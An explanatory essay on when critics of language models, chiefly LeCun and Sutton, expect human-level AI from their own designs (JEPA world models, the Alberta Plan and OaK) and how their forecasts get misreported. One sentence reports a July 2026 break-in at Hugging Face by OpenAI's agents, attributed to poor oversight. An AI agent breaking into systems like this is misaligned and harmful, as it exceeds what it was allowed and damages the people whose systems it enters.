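# When critics of language models expect human-level AI from their own designs

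## What the critics predict, and how to read a stated date

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train mainly to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and the companies that build them hope the same line of work will lead to human-level AI, meaning AI about as capable as people in every domain where people are capable. Roughly the same goal is more commonly called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A number of prominent researchers think language models will not reach it. Several of these critics have a design of their own, though, and when interviewers ask how long it will take, they tend to say between five and fifteen years. These estimates conflict with the conclusion that officials and commentators often find reassuring, that human-level AI must be far off if the leading approach cannot get there.

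Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, chairs AMI Labs, a startup that builds systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward signal), wants agents that never stop learning from their own experience. John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games Doom and Quake, pursues related ideas at his company Keen Technologies. François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, which tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles, wants to combine neural networks with an automatic search for short programs. Jeff Hawkins, founder of Numenta, bases his design on the structure of the human neocortex. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, combines neural networks with logical reasoning and other methods in one system.

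Three more critics have published no full design. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, says the field is moving from an age of scaling to a new age of research (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, thinks the remaining problems are solvable but hard. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks for nearly thirty years, says language models are not the main route to AGI.

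The comforting argument has reached policymakers. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz objects in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* that officials who make this claim, when pressed, often rule out only a very short window, yet set policy as though AGI were decades away. AI 2027 is a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027 and soon kills everyone. When one of its creators moved the date back, Marcus told his readers in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that they could "rest more easily".

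Marcus, in *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, also cites Sutton and Karpathy in support. They do support him on language models, but their dates are much less reassuring. Karpathy guesses about a decade, and Sutton has put even odds on something like AGI by 2040. Karpathy's timeline would have counted as short before ChatGPT. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* that a "short timeline" then meant a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years, while people with long timelines saw no sign of it in the next 30.

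LeCun does offer reassurance, but he bases it on the claim that recent AI incidents were preventable, which someone could believe and still expect human-level AI next year. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that these incidents, including the July 2026 break-in at the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, came from poor oversight and badly designed systems and were "totally preventable".

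### Language models and their three gaps

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that did come next more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then train it further, using people's ratings of its answers and, since about 2024, rewarding it for working through a problem in writing before it answers. An "agent" is usually a model of this sort running in a loop, where its output can trigger actions such as a web search or a line of code.

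LeCun's main objection to language models is that they have no model of the physical world. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that in an April 2026 lecture he defined a world model as a system that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. He thinks the method that works for text cannot produce one. A network can give a probability to each possible next word because words come from a fixed list, but there is no such list of possible next video frames, and most of a frame's detail, such as how each leaf will flutter, is unpredictable. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him telling a conference that language models are "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensor data.

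In *World Models*, his slides for the Brown lecture, LeCun (2026) compares the amount of data a language model and a child receive. A typical language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read at nine hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at some 2 million bytes a second through the optic nerves, has received more data, about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The comparison is rough, because most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier, and equal byte counts need not mean equal information. But it helps show why LeCun thinks text alone leaves a lot out.

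Sutton puts more weight on a different gap, which is that a language model does not learn while people use it. Once training ends, developers normally freeze the weights. The model can use whatever is in the current conversation, and software can save notes for it to reread later, but the network itself does not change. Continuing to train it is risky because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it acquires new ones. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls that problem "totally curable". He cares so much about learning during use because of what he and Javed, his co-founder at the startup Oak Lab, call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need correcting. He still credits language models with about a quarter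 of intelligence.

The remaining gap is planning. LeCun contrasts two ways to build an agent. One maps the situation straight to an action, which is how he thinks agents that run on language models work. The other considers several sequences of actions, uses a world model to predict where each would lead, and picks one that achieves the goal. His slides give the example of a trip from his New York office to Paris. The top-level plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport breaks down into going to the street and finding a taxi, and those steps break down further, with predictions at every level.

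This is the easiest of the three claims to dispute. Current models write out plans and reconsider them before acting, so "no reasoning", the phrase on LeCun's slides, is too strong. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a language model has no separate component that predicts the result of an action and checks it against the goal. The critics and the AI companies still disagree about whether that component is necessary.

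Many people besides the critics see these gaps. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, a leading developer of language models, has said that AGI still needs breakthroughs in continual learning, world models, and reasoning and planning. He and LeCun disagree less about what is missing than about whether to add it to language models or start from something else.

### Four targets behind "AGI by year X"

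A critic's date may refer to any of four events, and news reports tend to call all of them AGI.

The earliest milestone is researchers becoming convinced that a path will work. LeCun said at Brown that within five years, at the very best, "we might be convinced that we're on a good path", and added that this would not yet be human intelligence. A headline could easily misreport this as "LeCun: human-level AI in five years".

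Next is a small-scale prototype, a machine that shows all the essential abilities together in modest form, perhaps at the level of a young child or an animal. Parts of one already exist. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces the summary of V-JEPA 2, a system from LeCun's former group at Meta. Its developers trained it on over a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot footage, after which it could plan how to pick up and place objects with robot arms in laboratories it had never seen. This is a real result, but it covers only one component and is still far from such a prototype.

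A date can also refer to understanding the principles of intelligence, before anyone has built a human-level system. BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”* presents Sutton's one-in-four chance for 2030 as the chance that someone creates "something resembling AGI", but elsewhere he has given the same odds for understanding intelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher gives a 25% chance that someone finds the principles by 2030, and a 60% chance that a working human-level system follows within five years of the discovery. The chance of both is 0.25 × 0.6, or 15%.

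Only the last target is a system at human level, and definitions of that vary. LeCun avoids the term AGI because he regards human intelligence as highly specialised, though he has no doubt that machines will eventually surpass people. Others use a narrower economic test, such as whether AI can do all the work that people now do remotely. Toner prefers the vaguer "human-level AI" because it prompts people to ask "human-level at what?"

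People disagree about how far apart the four events are. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that five years passed between the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and ChatGPT, and that most of that time went on scaling up. AI companies now own the computers needed for this, so a new idea could go from paper to a full-size model much faster. LeCun expects slower progress, arguing that AI research has proved harder than researchers thought throughout its seventy years. A date for understanding the principles is therefore nearly a date for human-level AI if the essay is right, but the two could be decades apart if LeCun is.

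### Best cases, medians and remarks

A best-case forecast is a date that holds only if the research plan meets no unexpected obstacles. LeCun once gave five to ten years on that condition but said it would almost certainly not be met, so quoting the figure alone reverses his meaning.

A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. It has to allow for obstacles, so it falls later than a best-case date, often much later. Sutton's Alberta Plan, a research programme he wrote with two colleagues, has twelve stages. If each stage of a twelve-stage plan has a 90% chance of finishing on schedule, independently of the others, the chance that the whole plan finishes on schedule is 0.9¹², or about 28%. So even a researcher who is confident about every step should expect to miss the best-case date.

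Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives a true median from Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, who puts the full automation of remote work at 2045. A median still leaves out the spread. Two people can both say 2045 while one allows a 20% chance by 2032 and the other 2%. That difference probably matters more than the shared median to anyone deciding how urgently to prepare.

Many of the best-known estimates are remarks made in answer to an interviewer. In *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025), for example, Karpathy says he has watched about fifteen years of predictions turn out well or badly, and concludes, "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me." That is an honest account of an intuition, and possibly a good one, but he gives no probability, so nobody will be able to score it in 2035 the way they could score Sutton's odds.

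Answers also depend heavily on the question. In February 2026 an interviewer in India asked LeCun whether superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would arrive soon. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) reports that he replied, "Possibly not in mine," apparently meaning his lifetime. This isn't necessarily a change of mind from his five-to-ten-year figure, which was a best case for a less distant target.

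### Diagnosis and timeline

Critics make two kinds of claim, and evidence for one seldom supports the other. A diagnosis is a claim that language models lack something human-level AI needs. Researchers can test it now, at least in part, by giving models unfamiliar puzzles or robots to control. A timeline is a claim about how quickly people will solve the remaining problems, including some that nobody has noticed yet.

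A critic can be right that language models will stall but wrong about when their own method will succeed. Language models might stall for the reason LeCun gives, and his method might still take forty years. Companies might instead reach human-level AI in ten years by scaling up language models, in which case a critic who said "ten years" would be right about the date but wrong about the method. Or companies might fill the gaps in language models by attaching new parts to them, and both sides would then probably claim to have been right.

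Astral Codex Ten's essay applies the same split to the comforting argument that AGI is far away because it needs a new idea as important as the language model. It accepts the premise and estimates how long the idea will take to arrive. Language models are about nine years old, and Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again, suggests a median wait of nine more years and a 25% chance that the next such idea comes within three. The rule is crude, and nine years is very little history to build on. But people who conclude that AGI is far away also need an estimate of the wait, and they usually don't give one.

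LeCun, Sutton, Chollet and Hawkins could all be right that language models are insufficient for human-level AI, but they cannot all be right about the key ingredient unless the answer combines their ideas. Each timeline depends on its author having picked the right design, so their agreement about language models is not evidence for any one of their dates.

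## Yann LeCun: world models that predict in an abstract space

Yann LeCun's recent dates for human-level AI all refer to one research plan, centred on the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a method for learning a world model from video and other sensor data. He developed it at Meta and left in November 2025 to pursue it at his own company, AMI Labs. The credibility of his dates depends partly on how much of the plan already works.

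### How a JEPA learns

The design came out of a failed attempt to do with video what language models do with text. For about ten years, LeCun and his colleagues at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, hid part of a clip and trained a network to fill it in, hoping that the network would learn to represent the scene well. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that this had been "a complete failure" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Networks trained to repair damaged images learned poor features too. He blames the task rather than the networks, because the same networks learn good features when trained on labelled images.

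He attributes this to the unpredictable detail in video. When a camera pans around a room, the earlier frames don't show what painting is on the next wall, so a score that covers every pixel mostly measures errors that no system could have avoided.

JEPA training uses a different score. In V-JEPA, the version for video, one round goes like this:

1. Developers blank out the same region in about sixteen consecutive frames, which leaves them with a full clip and a damaged copy.
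2. An encoder, meaning a network that turns its input into a list of numbers, processes the damaged copy. A nearly identical encoder processes the full clip. Each list of numbers is a "representation" of its clip.
3. Another network, the predictor, receives the representation of the damaged copy and tries to output the representation of the full clip.
4. The training procedure measures the gap between the predictor's output and the full clip's representation, then adjusts the weights to shrink it.

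With x for the full clip, x′ for the damaged copy, E for the encoder and P for the predictor, training is meant to reduce ‖P(E(x′)) − E(x)‖². The target E(x) contains no pixels, so the encoder can record that leaves are moving and drop the path of each leaf. The predictor has a lower error when the target contains only things it can predict.

This freedom to drop information causes the main technical problem. Suppose the encoder and predictor both output only zeros for every clip. The error is then always zero, so training has nothing to improve, even though the system cannot tell a street from a kitchen. Researchers call this collapse. It can happen because the network in a JEPA helps produce its own target, and a constant target is the easiest to predict. Models that predict pixels avoid this because the pixels are fixed before training starts.

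LeCun published one remedy, contrastive training, in 1993. Developers also show the network pairs of images that they know to be different, and penalise it for giving them similar representations. A network that gives every image the same representation then scores badly. But when each representation is a long list of numbers, the method needs a great many of these pairs to keep the representations spread out.

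Newer methods do not use the unlike pairs. One family, which includes DeepMind's BYOL and FAIR's DINO and I-JEPA, uses distillation. Training corrects only the predictor and the encoder that sees the damaged copy. The encoder that sees the full input copies the other encoder's weights, usually with a delay. A constant output would still give zero error, so the formula does not rule out collapse. In practice collapse is rare, and theorists are still working out why.

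VICReg, also from FAIR, is easier to understand. It compares the representations of a batch of images and penalises the encoder if any number in the representation barely changes from one image to the next. It also penalises numbers that always rise and fall together, since otherwise the encoder could record the same fact many times over. LeCun told Fridman that contrastive training had been the only good answer until 2018 or so. By 2024 he counted half a dozen methods that work without unlike pairs.

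### Planning by search

A system trained on masked clips can describe what is happening in a video, but to plan, it also has to predict the effects of its own actions. Developers therefore hide the later part of a clip instead of a patch, and give the predictor an action as an extra input. With dashcam footage, the action might be turning the wheel ten degrees to the right, and the predictor has to output a representation of what the camera will record next.

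Suppose a robot has to move a bottle to the left side of a table. The encoder turns the current camera image into a representation, s₀. The designers supply a formula, called the objective, that gives a low number when the bottle is where they want it and a higher number the further away it is. The system proposes a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, a₃, and the predictor works out the state after each: s₁ from s₀ and a₁, then s₂ from s₁ and a₂, and so on. The system scores the last state against the objective, changes the actions, and repeats until the score stops improving. The robot moves only after this search is finished. The weights stay the same throughout, so the system isn't learning. LeCun adds that an objective can include limits on harmful behaviour, which is a large part of why he thinks such machines would be safe.

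Engineers call this model predictive control and have used it to plan rocket trajectories since the early 1960s. They could write down the equations for a rocket's motion, but nobody can do that for what happens in a kitchen, so LeCun wants a network to learn the equivalent from observation.

He also thinks search lets a system put more computation into harder questions. In a July 2025 conversation, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he pointed out that a language model spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question. A model that reasons in writing can write more for a harder question, which weakens this objection. LeCun replies that people do most of their thinking in a mental model and need paper only for mathematics and perhaps coding. Language models are especially strong in both of those areas.

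The unsolved part of LeCun's design is hierarchical planning, or planning at several levels of detail, which he calls "absolutely necessary" for complex actions. If a robot has ten possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10⁵⁰ possible fifty-step plans. Planners don't check every sequence, but nobody could plan a trip from New York to Paris as a series of muscle movements. LeCun told Fridman that nobody knows how to train a system to learn the right levels, and that this ability would not emerge from JEPA by itself. Any forecast he gives for the whole design therefore includes a guess about when someone will solve this problem.

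Fridman suggested that a language model could handle the upper levels of such a plan, and LeCun largely agreed. He said a language model can break a trip to Paris into steps as long as words can describe them and its training included similar plans, but words can't describe how to move one's body to stand up from a chair. The finished system might therefore contain a language model on top of something like JEPA. In the July 2025 conversation, he still saw turning thoughts into language as a role for language models.

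Other researchers doubt JEPA itself. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, accepts many of LeCun's past judgments but thinks JEPA is the wrong choice among methods of its type. Rajeev Chand, a venture investor, raised this criticism with LeCun on stage at the CES technology show in January 2025. Chand recounts in *A conversation with Yann LeCun, the godfather of AI* that LeCun replied that such critics wanted a demonstration and that it was too early for one.

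### The forecasts in order

LeCun was giving rough dates well before JEPA had a name. In April 2017 he told an audience at New York University that researchers were still decades away from machines that match human intelligence (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away From Matching*, Wall Street Journal). He added, in a passage that OODA Loop reproduced, that nobody had to worry about a secretive company finding the solution in five years, and no company did.

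In December 2023, as Meta's AI lab turned ten, LeCun said that AGI would not arrive any time soon. He then explained on LinkedIn that he meant "clearly not in the next 5 years", according to DailyAI's *Meta’s AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent* (2023). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had recently predicted that AI would match human intelligence within five years. LeCun's reply ruled out AGI before December 2028 but gave no date for its arrival. He expected cat-like or dog-like intelligence to come first, according to The Decoder.

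In March 2024, LeCun told Fridman that human-level AI would not arrive in a single event, because researchers would have to make learning from video, memory, reasoning and hierarchical planning each work and then make them work together. He thought this would take "at least a decade and probably much more", since there were bound to be problems that nobody had run into yet. He also estimated that matching one human brain would take 100,000 to a million of the graphics chips that AI companies use. At half a kilowatt to a kilowatt each, they would draw between 50 megawatts and a gigawatt, compared with about 25 watts for the brain. He thought computers might match the brain's raw computing power within a couple of decades, and that making such machines common would require new hardware.

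Shorter estimates appeared that autumn. Digital Watch's *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns* summarised a talk in which LeCun said human-level AI was many years off, possibly a decade. His best case of five to ten years, which depended on a condition he thought would almost certainly not be met, also dates from that autumn. BestHub's *Yann LeCun Discusses AI, Self‑Supervised Learning, and the Future of AGI*, a summary of his interview with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, gives the five to ten years without the condition and presents it as a revision of his earlier estimates of decades.

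At CES in January 2025, LeCun repeated his best-case estimate. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that AGI was thousands of days away, and LeCun agreed but asked how many thousands. If Meta's plan succeeded and met no obstacles, he said, "I don't see this happening for five to six years", which is about two thousand days (ETCentric, *CES*, 2025).

In a quick-fire round at the same event, Chand asked LeCun whether an AI agent would, within five years, conduct and write up research that a large AI conference such as NeurIPS would accept. LeCun said no, and he gave the same answer for ten years. A machine as capable as people in every domain could presumably write a conference paper, so someone who rules this out until 2035 can't expect human-level AI before then. LeCun gave one-word answers on a stage and may not have thought them through, but they fit "probably much more than a decade" far better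 than "five to six years".

The worst misreporting came two months later, after LeCun spoke at Nvidia's GTC conference. He forecast that systems of the kind he proposes would work at a small scale within three to five years, and that scaling them up to human level would come later. National Technology News then published *Meta chief AI scientist claims AGI will be viable in 3-5 years*, which repeats the headline's claim in its opening sentence. The quotations that follow are about open-source assistants and world models, and none supports that date.

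LeCun had earlier given the same three to five years for another target that also falls well short of human-level AI. In the World Economic Forum's *Debating technology*, while still at Meta, he predicted that a new paradigm for AI architectures would emerge in that time.

The July 2025 conversation was misreported in a similar way. LeCun said that machines matching or surpassing people in nearly every domain might arrive "possibly within the next decade". He then gave five years as the shortest time he could imagine for "at least being on a good path", and said it could be ten or more and would probably be more. The summary that Digital Watch placed above the transcript describes him as optimistic that human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, which mistakes his estimate for being on a good path for an estimate of when human-level AI could arrive.

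By December 2025 he was hedging about the level of intelligence as well as the date. In *EP20* (2025) of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, he said that reaching human level, or perhaps only dog level, would take five to ten years at the most optimistic, and could take twenty years or more. He regards dog-level intelligence as the hardest step, according to the hosts' description of the episode.

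His 2026 statements are mostly more cautious. In February he told the India AI Impact Summit that machines that rival human intelligence were still far off, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun Pushes Back on AGI Hype at India AI Summit* (2026). In his April lecture at Brown he predicted no more than a convincing path to such machines within five years, and Brown University quotes him calling the work "almost certainly much harder than we think". In May he forecast that language models would be largely obsolete within five years, which implies no date for human-level AI. Observer reported that at the VivaTech conference in June he said AMI Labs' systems might go "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", but not next year.

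### Whether his view has moved

The table converts these remarks into calendar years. The years are arithmetic from the date of each remark.

| Date | What he was dating | Earliest year he allowed | What he thought likelier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Matching human intelligence | None given | Decades, so the late 2030s or after | Castellanos |
| December 2023 | AGI | After 2028 | Not stated | DailyAI |
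| March 2024 | A complete human-level system | 2034 | "Probably much more" | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| January 2025 | Human-level AI | 2030 or 2031 | Not stated | ETCentric |
| July 2025 | Being on a good path | 2030 | Probably later | Digital Watch |
| December 2025 | Human level, or perhaps dog level | 2030 to 2035 | 2045 or later | The Information Bottleneck |
| April 2026 | Being convinced of a good path | Within five years, by 2031 | Much harder than researchers think | Brown University |

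Between March 2024 and January 2025, LeCun moved his earliest date for human-level AI from 2034 to 2030 or 2031. Some of that change probably reflects progress with JEPA, because at CES he also claimed clear evidence of common sense in his group's systems. By April 2026, his best case was finding a path to human-level AI by 2031, which would put human-level AI itself at some unstated later date.

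His expected timeline has changed much less. In 2017 he said "decades", which meant the late 2030s at the earliest, and at the end of 2025 he said "twenty years or more", which means 2045 or later. The common account that LeCun came to accept short timelines in 2024 describes only his best case. He has never given a probability, and everything in the table would fit either a 5% or a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2035.

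### Results so far, and AMI Labs

LeCun told Fridman that the original V-JEPA, which appeared in early 2024, was his group's first system to learn good representations of video. Researchers showed this by training a small classifier on top of the representations, which could identify the action in a clip fairly accurately. Early tests also suggested that the system could detect physically impossible events in a video, such as an object vanishing or jumping from one place to another.

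The developers of V-JEPA 2, the 2025 successor to V-JEPA, tested it on video benchmarks and robot arms. They report 77.3% accuracy on Something-Something v2, which requires the system to name the action in short clips of people handling objects. On Epic-Kitchens-100, the system has to predict what people will do next, using footage from cameras they wear while cooking. The right action was among its five best guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action, and the developers say this beat earlier systems built specially for the task. For the robot work, they gave the system a picture of the goal, and the objective was to minimize the distance between the predicted representation and the picture's.

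These results support the claim that a network can learn useful things about the physical world by predicting in an abstract space, and that a planner can use what the network learns. They don't yet show an advantage over language models on tasks that language models do well. They also provide no evidence about hierarchical planning, because picking up a cup and putting it down takes few steps.

LeCun's new company, AMI, is based in Paris and named for Advanced Machine Intelligence, the term he prefers to AGI. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Observer describes this as the largest seed round in the history of European startups. The investors include Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. AMI's chief executive is Alex LeBrun, a former head of engineering at FAIR, and its first partner was Nabla, the health-AI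 company he co-founded. AMI wants to sell systems for industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and health care.

The company has given several accounts of its schedule that are hard to reconcile. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*, an outside forecast covering events up to August 2026, collects them. LeCun told Wired at the launch that the first models would come out quickly, but he has also indicated that there might be no product for about five years. In July 2026 he told the BBC that the team would refine its model for the rest of the year and hoped for industrial uses in 2027. By August the company had released only theoretical papers about JEPAs, with no downloadable model or demonstration, so the best experimental evidence for the design still comes from LeCun's years at Meta.

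FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives a median date of May 2028 for AMI's first public product or model, with an 80% chance that it comes between March 2027 and January 2031. It gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat leading language models on a recognised benchmark before 2028. Its median for AMI's reported valuation at the end of 2027 is $4.5 billion, the same as the current valuation including the new investment, because it sees about an even chance that AMI will not raise another round by then.

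The 15% forecast covers a narrower question than whether LeCun is right. To count, AMI itself would have to release a system by the end of 2027 and test it against leading language models, not just other world models, on a widely recognised benchmark or under independent checks. Several of those steps depend on what the company chooses to do. LeBrun has called world models complementary to language models, so he may see little point in such a comparison. The forecaster also admits to believing in language models, which may lower the estimate, and ranks AMI last on every measure among the new AI labs that FutureSearch tracks.

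A win before 2028 would be strong evidence for LeCun. It would most plausibly come in physical reasoning or video planning, where he thinks language models are weak. Failure to win by then would be much weaker evidence against his forecasts, since he has given himself until 2031 just to become convinced that the path is good.

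## Richard Sutton and John Carmack: agents that learn from experience

Richard Sutton agrees with LeCun that human-level AI needs a world model and must plan with it, but disagrees about when the machine should learn. LeCun trains a network on recorded video and then plans with fixed weights. Sutton wants one agent that acts, plans and learns from experience at every moment, with no separate training phase. John Carmack brought Sutton into his company, Keen Technologies, in 2023 to pursue this, and Sutton left in 2026 to start his own. Unlike LeCun, Sutton has put probabilities on his dates for human-level AI, and his estimates have barely changed in about ten years.

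### Why Sutton calls language models a dead end

Sutton made his case at length in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A language model learns from records of what people did or wrote in a given situation, so in Sutton's view it only mimics people. He wants a machine to learn from what happens after it acts. Patel objected that a network would need a model of the world to predict so much text so well. Sutton replied that a language model can predict what a person would say, which is different from predicting what will happen.

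He also argues that language models have no goal. He likes the definition of intelligence given by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Predicting the next token is not a goal in Sutton's sense, because the prediction doesn't influence anything outside the model. Goals matter to him because they make some actions right and others wrong. A chess program that loses has evidence that it played badly, but on Sutton's account a language model gets no comparable signal after it answers someone, so it has nothing to check its knowledge against.

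Patel pointed out that models often notice a mistake halfway through a maths problem and start again, and that they had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton conceded that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He thinks maths is a special case, because a computer can work out the consequences of each step, whereas an agent has to learn what its actions do in the physical world.

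That concession covers more than maths. A coding agent that runs its program and sees a test fail has acted and seen the result, and developers now reward models for success on many such tasks. "No goal" therefore describes a model trained only on text better than it describes current agents. Sutton's complaint that models don't learn during use is harder to answer, because the weights usually stay the same even after a surprising conversation. One exception came up in the Sequoia Capital interview, where Khurram Javed of Oak Lab accepted that the coding company Cursor updates its autocomplete model from what users do. He called the method inefficient because it pools data from many people before each update, so no user can teach their own copy something specific.

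Patel suggested starting with a language model and adding learning from experience. Sutton agreed that nothing rules this out in principle. His objection comes from the history in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". In chess, Go and image recognition, researchers who built human knowledge into their systems made quick gains and then lost to general methods that used more computing power. Language models resemble both kinds of system, since they use enormous amounts of computation but take their knowledge from human text. Sutton expects them to lose in the same way, though he admits he is speculating about why this keeps happening. He was more tentative in a May 2026 lecture at MIT, where he said that "we just have to see" whether another approach will supersede language models, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

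Even if the pattern holds, we can't tell from it which kind of system will reach human level first. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from human games and beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. AlphaZero, which learned without human games, came later and was stronger. Likewise, a system that starts from human text could reach human level first, and one that learns only from its own experience could surpass it later.

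Sutton also thinks most of intelligence is common to all animals. He told Patel that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language "a small veneer on the surface". Patel raised the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of Arctic seal hunting, which involves so many steps that nobody could work them out alone, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton accepted the account but said imitation was a small addition to trial and error. This matters for timelines, because a machine with a squirrel's abilities would be close to human-level AI if Sutton is right, but most of the work would remain if Henrich's kind of learning is the hard part.

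### The Alberta Plan

Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022), in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, called their programme a plan for the next five to ten years, which puts its end between 2027 and 2032. They want an agent with four parts:

- Perception turns the stream of sensations into a summary of the agent's present situation, called the state.
- The policy chooses an action for each state.
- The value function predicts how much reward will follow from a state.
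- The transition model predicts what the next state and reward will be if the agent takes a given action. This is a world model in LeCun's sense.

All four parts keep learning as long as the agent runs.

The value function lets the agent learn from distant rewards. In chess, the reward comes only at the end. Suppose the agent puts its chance of winning at 50%, takes a bishop, and now puts it at 65%. The increase immediately reinforces the capture. This is temporal-difference learning, one of the techniques Sutton is known for. He thinks the same process can reward the steps of a ten-year project, such as building a company, as each one makes success look more likely.

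The first six of the plan's twelve stages rework standard reinforcement learning so that it can run indefinitely. Stages 7 to 11 add planning and build three successive prototypes. In the last stage, the agent helps a person or another machine make decisions. The stages don't have to happen strictly in order, and Sutton and colleagues say researchers can usefully start at any of them. They also call the last stages the least concrete.

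Sutton now considers stage 2, which he describes as continual deep learning, almost the most important, because it "unlocks everything else". The difficulty is easiest to see in the rule that stage 1 uses to adjust each weight:

new weight = old weight + α × error × input

The error is the gap between the right answer and the network's answer, and α, the step size, controls how far the weight moves. Developers usually set a single α for the whole network. A new example can then move weights that store old knowledge just as far as any others, which causes catastrophic forgetting. Sutton proposes giving every weight its own α and having the system learn those values too. With an error of 2 and an input of 1, a weight with an α of 0.1 moves by 0.2, while a weight with an α of 0.0001 moves by 0.0002. A network could learn new things without losing settled knowledge if it gave tiny step sizes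 to the weights that store that knowledge.

Networks that train for a long time also tend to lose the ability to learn anything new, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. Training starts from random weights, and Sutton says the variety they provide gets used up. His group's algorithm, continual backprop, works like ordinary training but keeps adding a few new units with random weights, and training then shows which of them are useful.

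### How OaK would form its own abstractions

Stage 11 of the plan is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. For example, "walk to the door" combines a way of walking with a rule to stop at the door. Formally, an option is a pair (π, γ), where π gives the probability of each action in each state and γ indicates whether to stop there. The knowledge is what the agent has learned about the results of carrying out its options.

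In his abstract for the NeurIPS conference, *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton sets out five steps by which an agent would build up such options. At MIT he illustrated the idea with a video of a baby playing with toys, and a baby with a rattle makes a convenient example:

1. The agent constructs features, which are signals computed from its experience, such as "the rattle is making a noise". It ranks them by how useful they seem.
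2. For each high-ranking feature, it sets itself the subtask of making that feature occur. Its score is the ordinary reward it collects on the way, plus a bonus if the feature is strong at the end. Because ordinary reward still counts, a painful way of reaching the rattle scores badly.
3. It learns an option that solves the subtask by trial and error. Here the option is to reach, grasp and shake, then stop when the noise comes.
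4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts the state in which the option will end and the total reward along the way.
5. It uses that model in planning, so the whole sequence of reaching, grasping and shaking becomes a single step in a longer plan.

The options also affect what the agent can perceive and attempt next, because new features can build on old ones. OaK adds a process that keeps checking whether each feature, subtask, option and model is useful. If the agent never uses an option's model in planning, it eventually drops the option and tries a subtask based on another feature.

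Sutton's proposal addresses the problem LeCun calls hierarchical planning. A robot with ten actions to choose from at each step has 10⁵⁰ possible fifty-step plans. If it instead chooses among ten options, each lasting about ten steps, a fifty-step plan is a sequence of five options, and there are only 100,000 such sequences. This helps only if the options are useful, which is why much of OaK concerns how to generate and replace them. Sutton thinks no designer could supply the right options in advance, because they depend on the world the agent finds itself in.

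### Which parts still lack a working algorithm

In a 2025 talk, Sutton divided OaK into eight processes that run in parallel and rated his progress on each. According to a summary of the talk by the blogger galtay, some processes seemed done, and some would be done if continual deep learning and meta-learning (learning how to learn) worked. Others had plenty of ideas behind them but no specific proposal, and the rest looked easy but had to wait for everything else.

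Constructing new features is one of the main unsolved problems. At MIT, Sutton said researchers must solve it and continual learning before they can build OaK. The original plan also describes perception as perhaps the least understood of the agent's four parts. It treats planning as unclear when the model is approximate, the world is partly random and steps last different lengths of time, all of which would be true for OaK.

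At MIT, Sutton said the field had needed continual learning for forty years, that solutions were beginning to take shape, and that "we don't have it yet". He gave this as the main reason he couldn't show large-scale examples of OaK. The plan was almost four years old by then, and continual learning, which he places at its second stage, was still an open problem. His group can work on later stages in the meantime, but the full design needs continual learning.

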